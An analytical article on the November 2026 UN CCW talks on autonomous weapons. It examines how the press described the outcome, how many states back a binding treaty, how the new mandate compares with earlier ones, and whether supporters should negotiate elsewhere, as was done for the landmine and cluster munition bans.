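"Collapse" is the most misleading of the common descriptions. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), published on a small AI news site, uses the word in its headline, but its summary reports an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord. The word would better fit the formal conference, where delegates never adopted an agenda and could not review the convention. The rest of the headline is too optimistic, because it reads as if a binding treaty is due in 2028, when only a report is.

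Inter Press Service, a news agency that concentrates on developing countries, ran the headline *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). But the article quotes Tariq Rauf, a former nuclear official, who describes two more years of work on an instrument. The headline is a forecast for now, and it may prove correct if a government refuses a protocol in 2028.

The Associated Press was more careful. In the version on ABC News, it wrote that the effort to set firm rules "ran aground", which is true because the conference set none. The headline, "agree to more talks", is less helpful. KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, ran the same report under a similar headline, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Many people read only the headline, and neither one mentions that the experts must now draft a document and address whether it should be binding. The report itself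 does include the word "elaborate".

NPR wrote that the talks "fall short of hopes for legally binding rules", which is accurate and makes clear what the reporter was comparing the result with. The report's opening sentence is weaker because it describes diplomats as agreeing "to start discussing options" for regulation. CCW members have discussed the subject since 2014, and their new task is to write something.

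The headline of Stanciuc's article for The Next Web uses "put off", which implies that rules will arrive later, but the mandate does not guarantee that. The headline of a report by the German news agency dpa in an Emirati newspaper, *محادثات أممية تفشل في التوصل إلى حظر ملزم قانوناً لـ «الروبوتات القاتلة»* (2026), describes the talks as failing to reach a legally binding ban. The report's first sentence is more accurate, stating that the talks ended without a mandate to begin negotiating one. Of the two outcomes, only the start of negotiations was a realistic prospect that week.

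Some reports overstated the outcome. Arab News ran the Associated Press report under the same headline as ABC News, with "no firm commitment to rein them in", but added a summary saying the talks ended with "a commitment to develop regulations" by 2028. The Reuters report, which Geo News also carried, described a pledge to hold discussions that would develop new rules within two years. The mandate promises less, since the result could be voluntary guidance on existing law. AFP's phrase "open path", in The New Indian Express, credits the conference with a possibility that already existed under the 2023 mandate.

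Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, probably had the best short description, "minimal consensus", because states agreed, but on little. Ziegler, a law professor at Lausanne, reposted an extract from that report on his blog beside the Swiss foreign ministry's announcement of "a significant step forward". The two descriptions are compatible, since a mandate to draft something goes further than the old mandate but was also about the least that the treaty's supporters would accept.

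日本時事新聞, the Japanese site that described the adopted text in detail, reported in a longer, more informative headline that states had failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules and that work on a written text would continue until 2028.

Italian coverage linked the talks to domestic politics. Cavalli (2026), in *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*, wrote on 2 December that the negotiation had fallen through, and suggested that the Italian government, which favours a treaty, could act at home by accepting amendments from AVS, an alliance of greens and the left. "Fallen through" fairly describes what happened to the negotiating mandate. But the newspaper's full headline refers to weapons under "remote and autonomous control", and the Geneva talks did not cover remotely piloted drones.

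### How many judgements were there?

Semblen collected 47 articles and posts about the talks from 30 sources, but far fewer journalists reached their own conclusions. ABC News, Arab News and KSL all published the work of one Associated Press reporter, Jamey Keaten. Internazionale and Geo News shared a Reuters story, and The Next Web relied largely on Politico and NPR. Seven outlets appear to have done their own reporting: the Associated Press, Reuters, AFP, dpa, NPR, Politico and Swissinfo.

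Those accounts mostly agree on the facts and differ more over whom to blame. Reuters wrote that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome, while the Swissinfo extract on Ziegler's blog names the United States as an opponent of a negotiating mandate. Both can be right, because the two governments' objections mattered at different stages.

Much of the remaining disagreement is in headlines and summaries, which editors often write. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster that used the same headline as ABC News, described a "watered-down agreement" in its own summary. Stop Killer Robots had already called the mandate "watered-down". The term is common, so an editor could have chosen it independently, but CNA used it without quotation marks, which makes it read as a neutral description.

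### Whose reasons did readers hear?

The Associated Press report quoted Nakamitsu, Stop Killer Robots, Fihn and Tegmark. It also quoted Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country was one of the seven behind the most ambitious plan. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," he said. The version on ABC News quotes no American, Russian or Israeli official, but it reports that Russia, like the United States, "wants a freer hand" to develop advanced weapons.

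The report may well be right about these governments' motive, but the reason they gave was that humanitarian law already covers the weapons. Readers who disagree still need to know that argument to understand why the talks went as they did and to judge whether two more years could change anything.

According to Semblen, Reuters reported the argument about existing law on 16 November, the day the conference opened, and outlets including Al-Monitor, NPR and the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated it. Haski left it out and attributed the three governments' opposition to the wars they are fighting. Stanciuc reported the American proposal for five more years of talks, then mentioned that the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. That order suggests a motive, but Stanciuc does not show that one led to the other.

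The timing probably explains some of the imbalance. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 in the morning, and Arab News had posted the Associated Press story before six, Geneva time. At that hour, a reporter can use statements from campaigners and officials who want publicity, but may have little chance of getting a considered explanation from a delegation that has just spent the night resisting a treaty. Columnists who wrote two or three days later had more time to seek one, so the imbalance in their work is harder to excuse.

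Deen did include an unusual criticism of the treaty supporters' side. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told him that many delegations increasingly see the EU as a "disruptive actor" and "hypocritical" because it speaks out strongly on Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran. This gives some background to the fight over observers, which most reports presented simply as Russian obstruction. But Rauf was giving a personal view and named no delegations. Delegations that resent the EU also don't necessarily support Russia's conditions, which even the United States had opposed.

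Deen's explanation of American and Russian influence is confused. He called the two countries "veto-wielding permanent members of the UN Security Council", but that veto does not apply in the CCW, where any state party, including Panama, could have blocked the mandate just as easily.

He also devoted much of the article to recent drone attacks, including strikes in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, over one weekend. He introduced drones as the main example of autonomous weapons but gave no evidence that the drones in these attacks had chosen their own targets. Covering the attacks alongside the talks makes the consequences of the decision in Geneva seem more immediate than the evidence supports.

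### Did any commentator welcome the result?

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry, who had led the process, gave the warmest verdicts. None of the commentators above defended the American or Russian position or argued that the world was better off without a treaty.

Some scepticism about a treaty predated the conference. In February, Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that UN negotiations on military AI risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes him. Horowitz was writing after a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI, where China, Israel, Russia and the United States had declined to sign a joint declaration.

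Their refusal supports Horowitz's concern, because diplomats can write rules that the countries with the most advanced weapons then ignore. Washington's refusal to sign a joint declaration in February also gave other governments reason to doubt the American case in November that a voluntary instrument would be the quick and practical option. CIGI cited the warning in arguing for shared limits. It feared that without them, military decisions could outpace human understanding and conflicts could escalate.

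After the previous Review Conference failed in Geneva, *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021), an article for Fortune, added in its headline that this "might be a good thing". Opponents of a treaty may welcome a failure because nobody is then writing one, while supporters may hope that a clear breakdown will free them to negotiate without the countries that object. The 2026 compromise gave neither group much to celebrate, because drafting will go ahead and the objectors will take part in it.

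## How many states want a binding treaty?

Many critics of the November decision said that a few governments had overridden a large majority. Haski put the majority at more than a hundred countries, and Hehir told Edwards that "a clear global majority has spoken". Published figures for that majority range from 66 to 163 because they measure different things. Apart from the UN votes, nearly all come from Stop Killer Robots or its monitoring project, Automated Decision Research.

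### The campaign's counts

The campaign's largest figure is 130 states. Automated Decision Research counted every state whose government has expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since it began monitoring. Campaigners had earlier cited more than 120. The tally is cumulative, so it could still include a state whose supportive government has since lost office. It also includes states that haven't said what the treaty should contain or how soon they want one.

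The 130 states that favour a binding treaty include some outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties, so the figure is a poor guide to the balance of opinion inside the conference. Van Rooijen told Edwards that "the vast majority of states worldwide" favour a binding instrument and that only about a dozen oppose one. The UN has 193 members, so 130 is about two-thirds of the world's states, and roughly fifty are in neither group.

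A narrower count covers states that are ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. It began in September 2025, when Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* described them as a third of the CCW's parties. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined that November, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* Another 26 countries followed in March 2026. In August Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 states, including 66 parties. Four more countries then endorsed an updated statement from Brazil, and by 4 September the total was 76 states, 70 of them parties.

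The figure of 76 is better evidence than the 130, since these governments were responding to a draft with a decision approaching. But Brazil called in its statements for negotiations on "an instrument" and did not say that it had to be binding. Automated Decision Research acknowledges that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legal instrument. Human Rights Watch left out that qualification in September, when it described a record 76 states as "supporting negotiations on legally binding rules".

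Automated Decision Research counts group statements as well as individual ones, so a country can enter the tally without its own diplomats saying anything. The March increase, for example, included a statement by the African Group. The 76 endorsed versions of the text from between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The count doesn't cover the final version, though most of the 76 would probably have accepted it as a starting point too, as Human Rights Watch did.

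Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published a new figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 98 states either supported a binding protocol or were open to one, so the title overstates their support. A government that is only open to a protocol might sign one if its allies did, or might be just as content with guidelines.

Much of the press coverage probably drew on the figure of 98. The Brussels Times wrote of "nearly 100 countries", a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune gave "around 100", and BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian article, gave more than 100. The coverage also attributed stronger demands to these countries. The Brussels Times said they backed negotiations on a binding ban, and the Reuters report said they backed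 binding rules "within a short timeframe". Løvold counted only about a dozen states in favour of the one-year deadline, so the campaign's full request had far less support than its headline figure suggests.

Van Rooijen's estimate of about a dozen opponents is plausible. EU diplomats named seven governments as resisting binding rules in Geneva. Among other states, Belarus and North Korea voted against October's resolution, and India has opposed a treaty in the past. The core of the group has been stable. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, listed five states that "strongly opposed" any new measures at the 2018 talks: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. All but Australia were on the diplomats' list eight years later.

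Opponents of a binding treaty are much more prominent in the discussions than they are among states as a whole. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' March session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Many of the treaty's other supporters say little at the talks where the text is written.

### The votes at the United Nations

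The largest figure is the 163 states that voted for October's First Committee resolution, which only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea opposed. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* correctly describes this in its title as support for a resolution.

Its call to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" goes further than the November mandate but leaves the legal form just as open. A government could vote for it and then work for a political declaration. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, although a few weeks later EU diplomats listed all four among the governments resisting binding rules. Citing the 163 as supporters of a treaty therefore overstates the case.

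The UN has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Draft resolutions go to the First Committee in the autumn and then to the full General Assembly, where attendance can be higher. The shares below are out of all states that voted or abstained.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% | Governments' views and a UN report |
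| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% | Consultations in New York |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% | Finish the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% | Same text |
| First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 92% | Advance to negotiations on an instrument |

The rise from 156 votes in the 2025 committee to 163 a year later may reflect higher attendance rather than growing support. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives figures for 2025 that add up to 169 states, compared with 177 in 2026, and the share in favour hardly changed. The 2025 text received 164 votes in the full Assembly that December, according to the record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

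The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete its work on the elements "with a view to future negotiations", whereas the 2026 resolution asked it to move on to negotiations. Support held up even though governments were agreeing to more, which is a better sign for the treaty's supporters than seven extra votes.

The number of votes against was the same in 2023 and 2026, but the opponents also changed. *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the first five as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Of these, only Belarus and Russia were still voting no in 2026. Israel and North Korea had moved from abstaining to opposing. The United States was not among the opponents in 2023 or in 2024, when the United Nations recorded only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. It had joined them by 2026, as the resolutions came closer to asking for negotiations.

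### What a majority can achieve

If all 98 states in the campaign's conference count were parties to the CCW, they made up about 77 per cent of its 128 parties. They would have had enough votes for a simple majority (65) or a two-thirds majority (86). Supporters would still have had a two-thirds majority if up to 12 of the 98 were not parties, and a simple majority if up to 33 were not.

The firmer count is of the 70 parties that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, about 55 per cent of the total and only five more than a simple majority. In August, the campaign counted 66, one more than a majority. Under the Article 8 procedure, a majority of parties can bring about a negotiating conference, so a few hesitant governments could decide whether it succeeds.

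Under the CCW's consensus rule, one objection could have blocked Schialer's mandate even if the other 127 parties had supported it. Four of the five states that opposed October's resolution are parties to the convention, so any of them could have blocked the mandate. The fifth, North Korea, has not joined.

A First Committee resolution passes if more states vote for it than against, and abstentions do not count. With 168 states voting yes or no, 85 yes votes would have been enough, so the resolution's 163 were 78 more than it needed. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, so the 163 states could tell the CCW's members what they wanted but could not stop Russia from refusing the word "negotiate" three weeks later.

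The critics are therefore right that a minority prevailed over a majority in November, at least on whether to open negotiations. It is harder to say how large the majority for a binding protocol would have been, because the consensus rule lets governments declare support with little risk of having to act on it. A government that expects the United States or Russia to refuse can say it is open to a treaty, please campaigners at home, and never have to decide whether to give up a weapon. Some of the 98 might have been more cautious if their votes could have decided the outcome.

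### How firm is the support?

Several important governments neither clearly support nor clearly oppose a binding treaty. Britain argued in 2018 that existing law was sufficient, according to UNA-UK, but in November 2026 it joined France and Germany in proposing negotiations that left the legal form undecided. Britain had changed its position only on whether to negotiate. BriefTea's summary reports that all three governments resisted being bound.

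France and Germany were more flexible than that suggests, since their own proposals left room for binding rules. Either could have signed Brazil's statement or voted for October's resolution without changing its position. Whether they count as "open to" a protocol depends mostly on how generously one reads their proposals. The treaty's advocates probably need these two governments' support more than any other's, because both countries are major arms producers that have not ruled out negotiations.

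**China** abstained in both 2023 and 2026. In 2018 its diplomats said they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. A later Chinese paper described unacceptable weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, impossible to switch off, free of human involvement throughout, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban defined this way would restrict China very little. A count of supporters and opponents doesn't show that China might back a treaty on condition that it covers almost nothing.

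India seems to have softened its opposition to a treaty. *What solutions are available?*, an advocacy page from about 2024, lists India as an opponent of a treaty, along with the United States, Russia and Israel. In its report on an earlier round of talks, Stop Killer Robots said that India, Russia and Israel had warned that they would not negotiate a legal instrument. India then voted against the 2023 resolution but not the 2026 one.

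The change may reflect differences between the resolutions more than a shift in India's position. In 2023 the General Assembly started its own work on the subject by asking the Secretary-General for a report. In 2026 it urged the CCW to act, and India can block decisions there because the CCW works by consensus. A government that wanted to keep the subject under that rule could have opposed the 2023 resolution and tolerated the 2026 one without becoming more supportive of a treaty.

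Ukraine has perhaps the strongest reasons of any state both to want limits on these weapons and to avoid them. It suffered the Zaporizhzhia strike and has tested autonomous drones itself. It did not vote against October's resolution, and the EU diplomats did not name it among the governments resisting binding rules. But its army has an obvious use for drones that jamming cannot stop, and Russia would almost certainly stay outside any treaty.

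Ukraine has already faced this choice with landmines. It had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined, and in June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree to leave it. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to withdraw the same year. All six had joined a binding treaty, a much stronger commitment than telling a campaign that they were open to a protocol, and they still changed their minds when they thought their defence required it.

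## Was this outcome worse than those of earlier rounds?

The November 2026 mandate gives the expert group a bigger job than any earlier CCW decision on autonomous weapons did. But like the earlier decisions, it doesn't commit anyone to a treaty, and campaigners have objected to that each time.

| Decision | Task for the experts | Meeting time | Report due | Legal form | Campaigners' verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
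| 2018 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations | 7 days in 2019 | 2019 | Not addressed | Talks "limp forward" |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures | 10 days in 2022 | 2022 | Open, with existing protocols as one example | "Shockingly short", "wholly inadequate" |
| 2023 | "Formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument" | 10 days a year, 30 in all | 2026, preferably finished in 2025 | Not prejudged | Halfway through, "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome |
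| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument | 10 days a year, 20 in all | 2028 | Not prejudged, but the report must address a protocol | "Watered-down", "disappointing" |

### The 2018 and 2021 decisions

When CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2013, they asked only for an informal meeting "to discuss the questions" these raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created the expert group to explore options and agree on possible recommendations. The group still had that task in November 2018, when Russia insisted on cutting the next year's meetings from ten days to seven, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

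Stop Killer Robots, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had been fairly positive just before that decision. In its *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch thanked the group's chair for a "substantive outcome", a report that affirmed human responsibility. After the cut, campaigners said the talks would "limp forward". The following March, Wareham told delegates that the campaign was "dismayed" to see a small group of states limit "the ambition of the majority" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). She also regretted that the documents in front of them only summarized the discussions.

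The lost days mattered less than campaigners feared. SIPRI later reported that the chair added three days of informal sessions, bringing the total to ten. In November 2019, states broadly agreed that seven days had been too few, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). That year they also endorsed 11 guiding principles, which India says the 2026 elements build on.

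The Review Conference of December 2021 told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* called this an "ambiguous mandate" and a "disgraceful representation" of the year's work. Human Rights Watch (2021) called the lack of a substantive outcome "a wholly inadequate response" and held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Kahn reported that the American representative considered the experts' instructions "a dream mandate" because they ruled nothing out.

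The 2022 session suggests the campaigners were right about that mandate. Delegates spent most of the final week on their report, and the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022) contains no new measures. It restates that countries are responsible for their unlawful acts and must comply with humanitarian law. It lists the options that delegations had discussed, from a binding treaty to no further legal measures. Eleven states had submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol, but the group's main recommendation was to "intensify the consideration of proposals".

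### From elements to an instrument

The 2023 mandate gave the group something specific to produce. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) quotes the mandate in full, including the hope that the experts would finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The experts needed every remaining session and did not finish until September 2026.

Halfway through, success looked unlikely. Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the group "couldn't be further away" from an outcome that would protect the world from these weapons. She works for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace league that belongs to the campaign. Even the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in March 2026 that agreeing on non-binding elements was a challenge, according to ThePrint.

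The change from "formulate" in 2023 to "elaborate" in 2026 means little by itself, because the experts already had to "elaborate" measures in 2022 and elaborated none. The important change, and a real step towards a text, is the move from a set of elements, which is closer to an outline, to an instrument that states could adopt.

This outcome is a smaller step towards a treaty, because the mandate prescribes content close to what the United States wanted. According to the automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American delegate asked for more work on how the rules of international humanitarian law apply and on measures to help states comply. The delegate even spoke of "the elaboration of an instrument". The November mandate asks for much the same, although treaty supporters added the question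 of whether the law needs developing and the recommendation on legal form.

In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported, Portugal proposed a "compendium" of how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and other delegations replied that the problem was too urgent for stock-taking. If the experts never go beyond existing law, the 2028 instrument could amount to the same kind of compendium.

The 2026 mandate is weaker than its predecessors in two respects. Under the 2021 text, international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" were to guide the work, but the 2026 mandate refers only to humanitarian law. The experts also have 20 days to write a whole instrument, though they took 30 to agree on its elements. The American delegate had warned in September that an instrument would need more detailed work than before and "almost certainly" more sessions each year.

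Finishing on time would not guarantee a decision either. The report goes to an annual meeting of the states parties. Varella (2025) writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and dealt only with administration. Three regional groups had failed to find a chair for it.

### What survived the September 2026 session

Whether the new mandate builds on earlier work depends largely on what the experts produced. Since 2024, In den Bosch had been revising a draft known as the rolling text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written just before the final session, listed the parts of the draft that states had to keep, so the paper can serve as a checklist.

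The draft had already lost one important limit. In December 2025 it still restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted this rule back because other targets can stop being military. For example, an army may use a civilian bus to move soldiers and then return it to ordinary service before the weapon strikes.

The ICRC called the definition of autonomous weapons essential, and it survived in a fairly broad form. In den Bosch said, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also explained that the exception for targets chosen by people covers a weapon sent against a particular formation that officers have identified, but not one that picks its own targets from a category. A drone released to hunt for any tank would therefore count as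 autonomous.

The ICRC wanted to keep the requirement for human judgement and control, along with the detailed measures for applying it. The requirement survived, and the United States praised the paragraphs explaining it. But Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance, and France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission among the missing elements. Some version of those limits was probably still in the draft on 4 September, because Turkey explained that day how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters.

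Predictability fared worst. The ICRC had asked states to keep both the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects and the requirement that weapons be predictable and explainable, but states dropped both. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. This requirement keeps some of the idea but is much easier to satisfy.

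The final text includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, but France said experts still had to discuss the technical details of testing and evaluation.

In den Bosch called the agreed text "a monumental result". Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. Both assessments are reasonable. The experts agreed on a definition for the first time, and even the United States said one had "long eluded" them. But most of what they cut would have restricted what armies can build or use.

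Some governments also limited what the remaining text could lead to. Turkey accepted the text, but stated before the adoption that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It added that "must" in the elements only reflects obligations that each state already has. This position conflicts with AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which described the agreement as "a first step towards talks on a possible international treaty".

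### Are repeated verdicts of failure informative?

The campaigners' complaint has barely changed. In 2019 they said that a small group of states was limiting the majority, in 2021 that a minority was using consensus to hold the majority "hostage", and in 2024 that the minority was winning "again". They have also warned throughout that time is running out.

This consistency makes the verdicts a poor measure of progress. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so they counted any decision without that mandate as a failure, whether it produced a list of options or a draft instrument. The verdicts are accurate about states' refusal to negotiate, but they don't show whether one refusal left the talks in a better position than another.

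Campaigners used milder language in 2026 than in 2021. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called the 2021 conference "a car crash", Kahn reported. Five years later, speaking for Human Rights Watch, she called the result "disappointing". Stop Killer Robots used "disgraceful" in 2021 and "watered-down" in 2026. The change is consistent with the stronger mandate, but it may also reflect tactics. In 2021 campaigners were urging states to take the subject elsewhere and had good reason to declare the CCW a lost cause. In 2026 they had just spent months asking it for a mandate.

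Campaigners' forecasts have been less reliable than their descriptions of the talks. In 2021 Stop Killer Robots wrote that a process outside the CCW looked like "the only pathway forward to achieve substantive progress". The CCW then produced the draft that the campaign recommended in August 2026 as a starting point for negotiations. Varella's pessimism in 2024 was half right. The group did agree on a text, but it lacked the protections she probably had in mind. Campaigners who expect nothing from 2028 may be underestimating the experts again, although forecasts that there will be no treaty mandate have been right every time so far.

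### Slow progress or useful delay?

Supporters of the process can point to steady progress. In 2019 campaigners complained that delegates had only summaries to discuss, but by 2024 the delegates had a draft, and in 2026 they agreed on one. Some opponents have also softened their positions. According to UNA-UK, the United States was among five states that in 2018 opposed any work towards a treaty or even a "political declaration". It proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021 and a non-binding instrument in 2026. If this progress continues, the experts could have a text by 2028, which states could turn into a protocol by agreeing on its legal form.

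But the American position has moved only towards a voluntary document, so the talks could keep making progress and still end without a treaty. Russia has moved less. It told September's preparatory meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussions.

On the less hopeful reading, each extension mainly gives armies time. Clare Conboy, a spokesperson for the campaign, said in 2021 that technology was "really beginning to outpace" the diplomacy. Kahn cited a UN report that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had probably tracked and targeted fleeing fighters in Libya. Since then the war in Ukraine has brought tests of autonomous drones and the Zaporizhzhia strike. Each of these mandates would have suited a government that wanted to finish developing such weapons before accepting any limits.

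That doesn't prove that delay is the purpose, or even that it always hurts the chances of a treaty. Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the 2021 conference, told Kahn that states negotiating the bans on landmines and cluster munitions knew exactly what they were giving up, but that they did not with autonomous weapons. A few years of use could make the rules easier to write, because diplomats would know which weapons fail and how. But if the weapons work well, states could find the rules harder to accept.

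The September session is the best evidence so far, and it slightly favours the less hopeful reading. States agreed on the definition and the general principles but dropped several of the specific limits in the final days. Those limits have the most practical effect, and they should have become firmer over three years of drafting if the talks were moving towards a protocol. However, drafters working by consensus often settle the easy parts first, so the limits could still be restored.

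The March 2027 session should help show which it is. If the chair's first draft restores predictability and the limits on changing a mission, and the United States and Russia negotiate over the wording, the talks are probably still building towards rules that constrain at least some states. If those governments treat the September text as the most they will accept, another two years will mainly produce a tidier version of it. The weapons armies buy in the meantime will also matter. If a state fields a drone that can choose its own targets and then asks for an exception that covers it, that would be strong evidence that the delay had shaped the law.

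## Should treaty supporters negotiate somewhere else?

In December 2021, after the previous Review Conference failed to open negotiations, Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called on committed states to "take the lead on an external process". Coyle wanted a breakthrough like those on landmines and cluster munitions. In a comment published alongside a Stop Killer Robots press release, Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK expected a majority of states to start work on a treaty in 2022. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* called the conference's outcome "neither surprising nor troubling".

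Five years later, no group of governments had begun negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. Anyone who proposes such talks again after November 2026 has to explain why the idea would work this time.

### Who wants to leave?

The clearest call came from Max Tegmark, who on 21 November urged states to take the issue "elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). He probably meant the UN General Assembly, but may have meant a new conference of willing states. Løvold concluded the same day that states serious about protecting people would have to act elsewhere, but did not name a forum.

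Coyle, now at Human Rights Watch, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots both criticised the mandate, but The New Indian Express quotes neither of them on leaving the CCW or on plans for 2027 and 2028.

Their organisations have taken different positions on the forum over time. Stop Killer Robots told governments in August that starting negotiations mattered more than the forum. In an earlier appeal, it had asked states to meet again in New York and pass a more ambitious General Assembly resolution. In 2022, Human Rights Watch argued for leaving the CCW, and in 2025 it still called the General Assembly "a more inclusive forum". By September 2026 it was asking the CCW for a mandate. Changing tactics when the prospects change is reasonable, but this record makes it hard to predict what either organisation will recommend next.

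Governments' preferences matter more, and so far they have mostly preferred Geneva. In September 2025, 42 countries declared themselves ready to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. October's General Assembly resolution was also addressed to the CCW's members. A government that supported the declaration or the resolution may not want to negotiate elsewhere.

### The available routes

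Supporters lose little by staying in the CCW until 2028. They would attend the two expert sessions each year, press for a recommendation in favour of a protocol, and learn whether the United States and Russia would accept one.

Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere and still work in the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) pointed out that an outside process does not stop work in the CCW, and that the 2019 guiding principles call the convention "an appropriate framework" rather than the only one. But it reported that some governments privately feared appearing to act in bad faith. That worry may be stronger in 2027, because the same governments have just agreed to a two-year mandate.

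A conference called by a majority of parties under Article 8 would be a middle course, but it may not remove the veto. Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that the conference would also need consensus.

The General Assembly can convene a conference by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2015, after a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, 138 states voted to set up a working group. The group recommended negotiations, and 123 states voted for them in 2016. Delegates met in New York for a total of four weeks between March and July 2017. They adopted the treaty with one abstention and one vote against, from the Netherlands, which could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

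This route has drawbacks for campaigners. The final drafting sessions in 2017 excluded them and the Red Cross, as the closed talks in Geneva did. A conference also probably couldn't begin before 2028 if supporters wait for the First Committee's next session, in autumn 2027.

### How states banned landmines and cluster munitions

The remaining route is for willing states to organise their own negotiations. They have done this twice after the CCW disappointed them.

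The CCW's first Review Conference, in 1995 and 1996, tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended the meeting by challenging them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Canada and a core group of other governments then developed the text at conferences in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels.

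To take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty that year. Other states could attend only as observers. The talks took less than three weeks. Substantive changes needed a two-thirds majority, though nobody called a vote. The United States sought a geographic exception and looser definitions, and campaigners successfully lobbied against both.

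The cluster munitions treaty followed the same pattern. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs fail to explode until somebody disturbs them. Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in 2006. At a CCW conference a few months later, several members proposed negotiating a protocol on them, others objected, and Norway announced on the last day that it would start its own process.

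Forty-six states met in Oslo in February 2007 and agreed to aim for a ban by the end of 2008. More than a hundred worked on the text in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. The core group wrote the drafts itself and avoided the square brackets that later filled Schialer's draft mandate. States adopted the convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008, again without a vote. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave them up during the final conference.

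| Treaty | From launch to adoption | States in the final talks | Members in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmines, 1997 | 11 months | 120 | 164 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 15 months | 107 | 110 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | 7 months | 124 | 68 |

The outside processes were fast largely because governments had to accept the goal before they could negotiate. The possibility of a vote then discouraged anyone from holding out over details. These two rules stopped opponents of a ban from blocking it but did not persuade them to support it.

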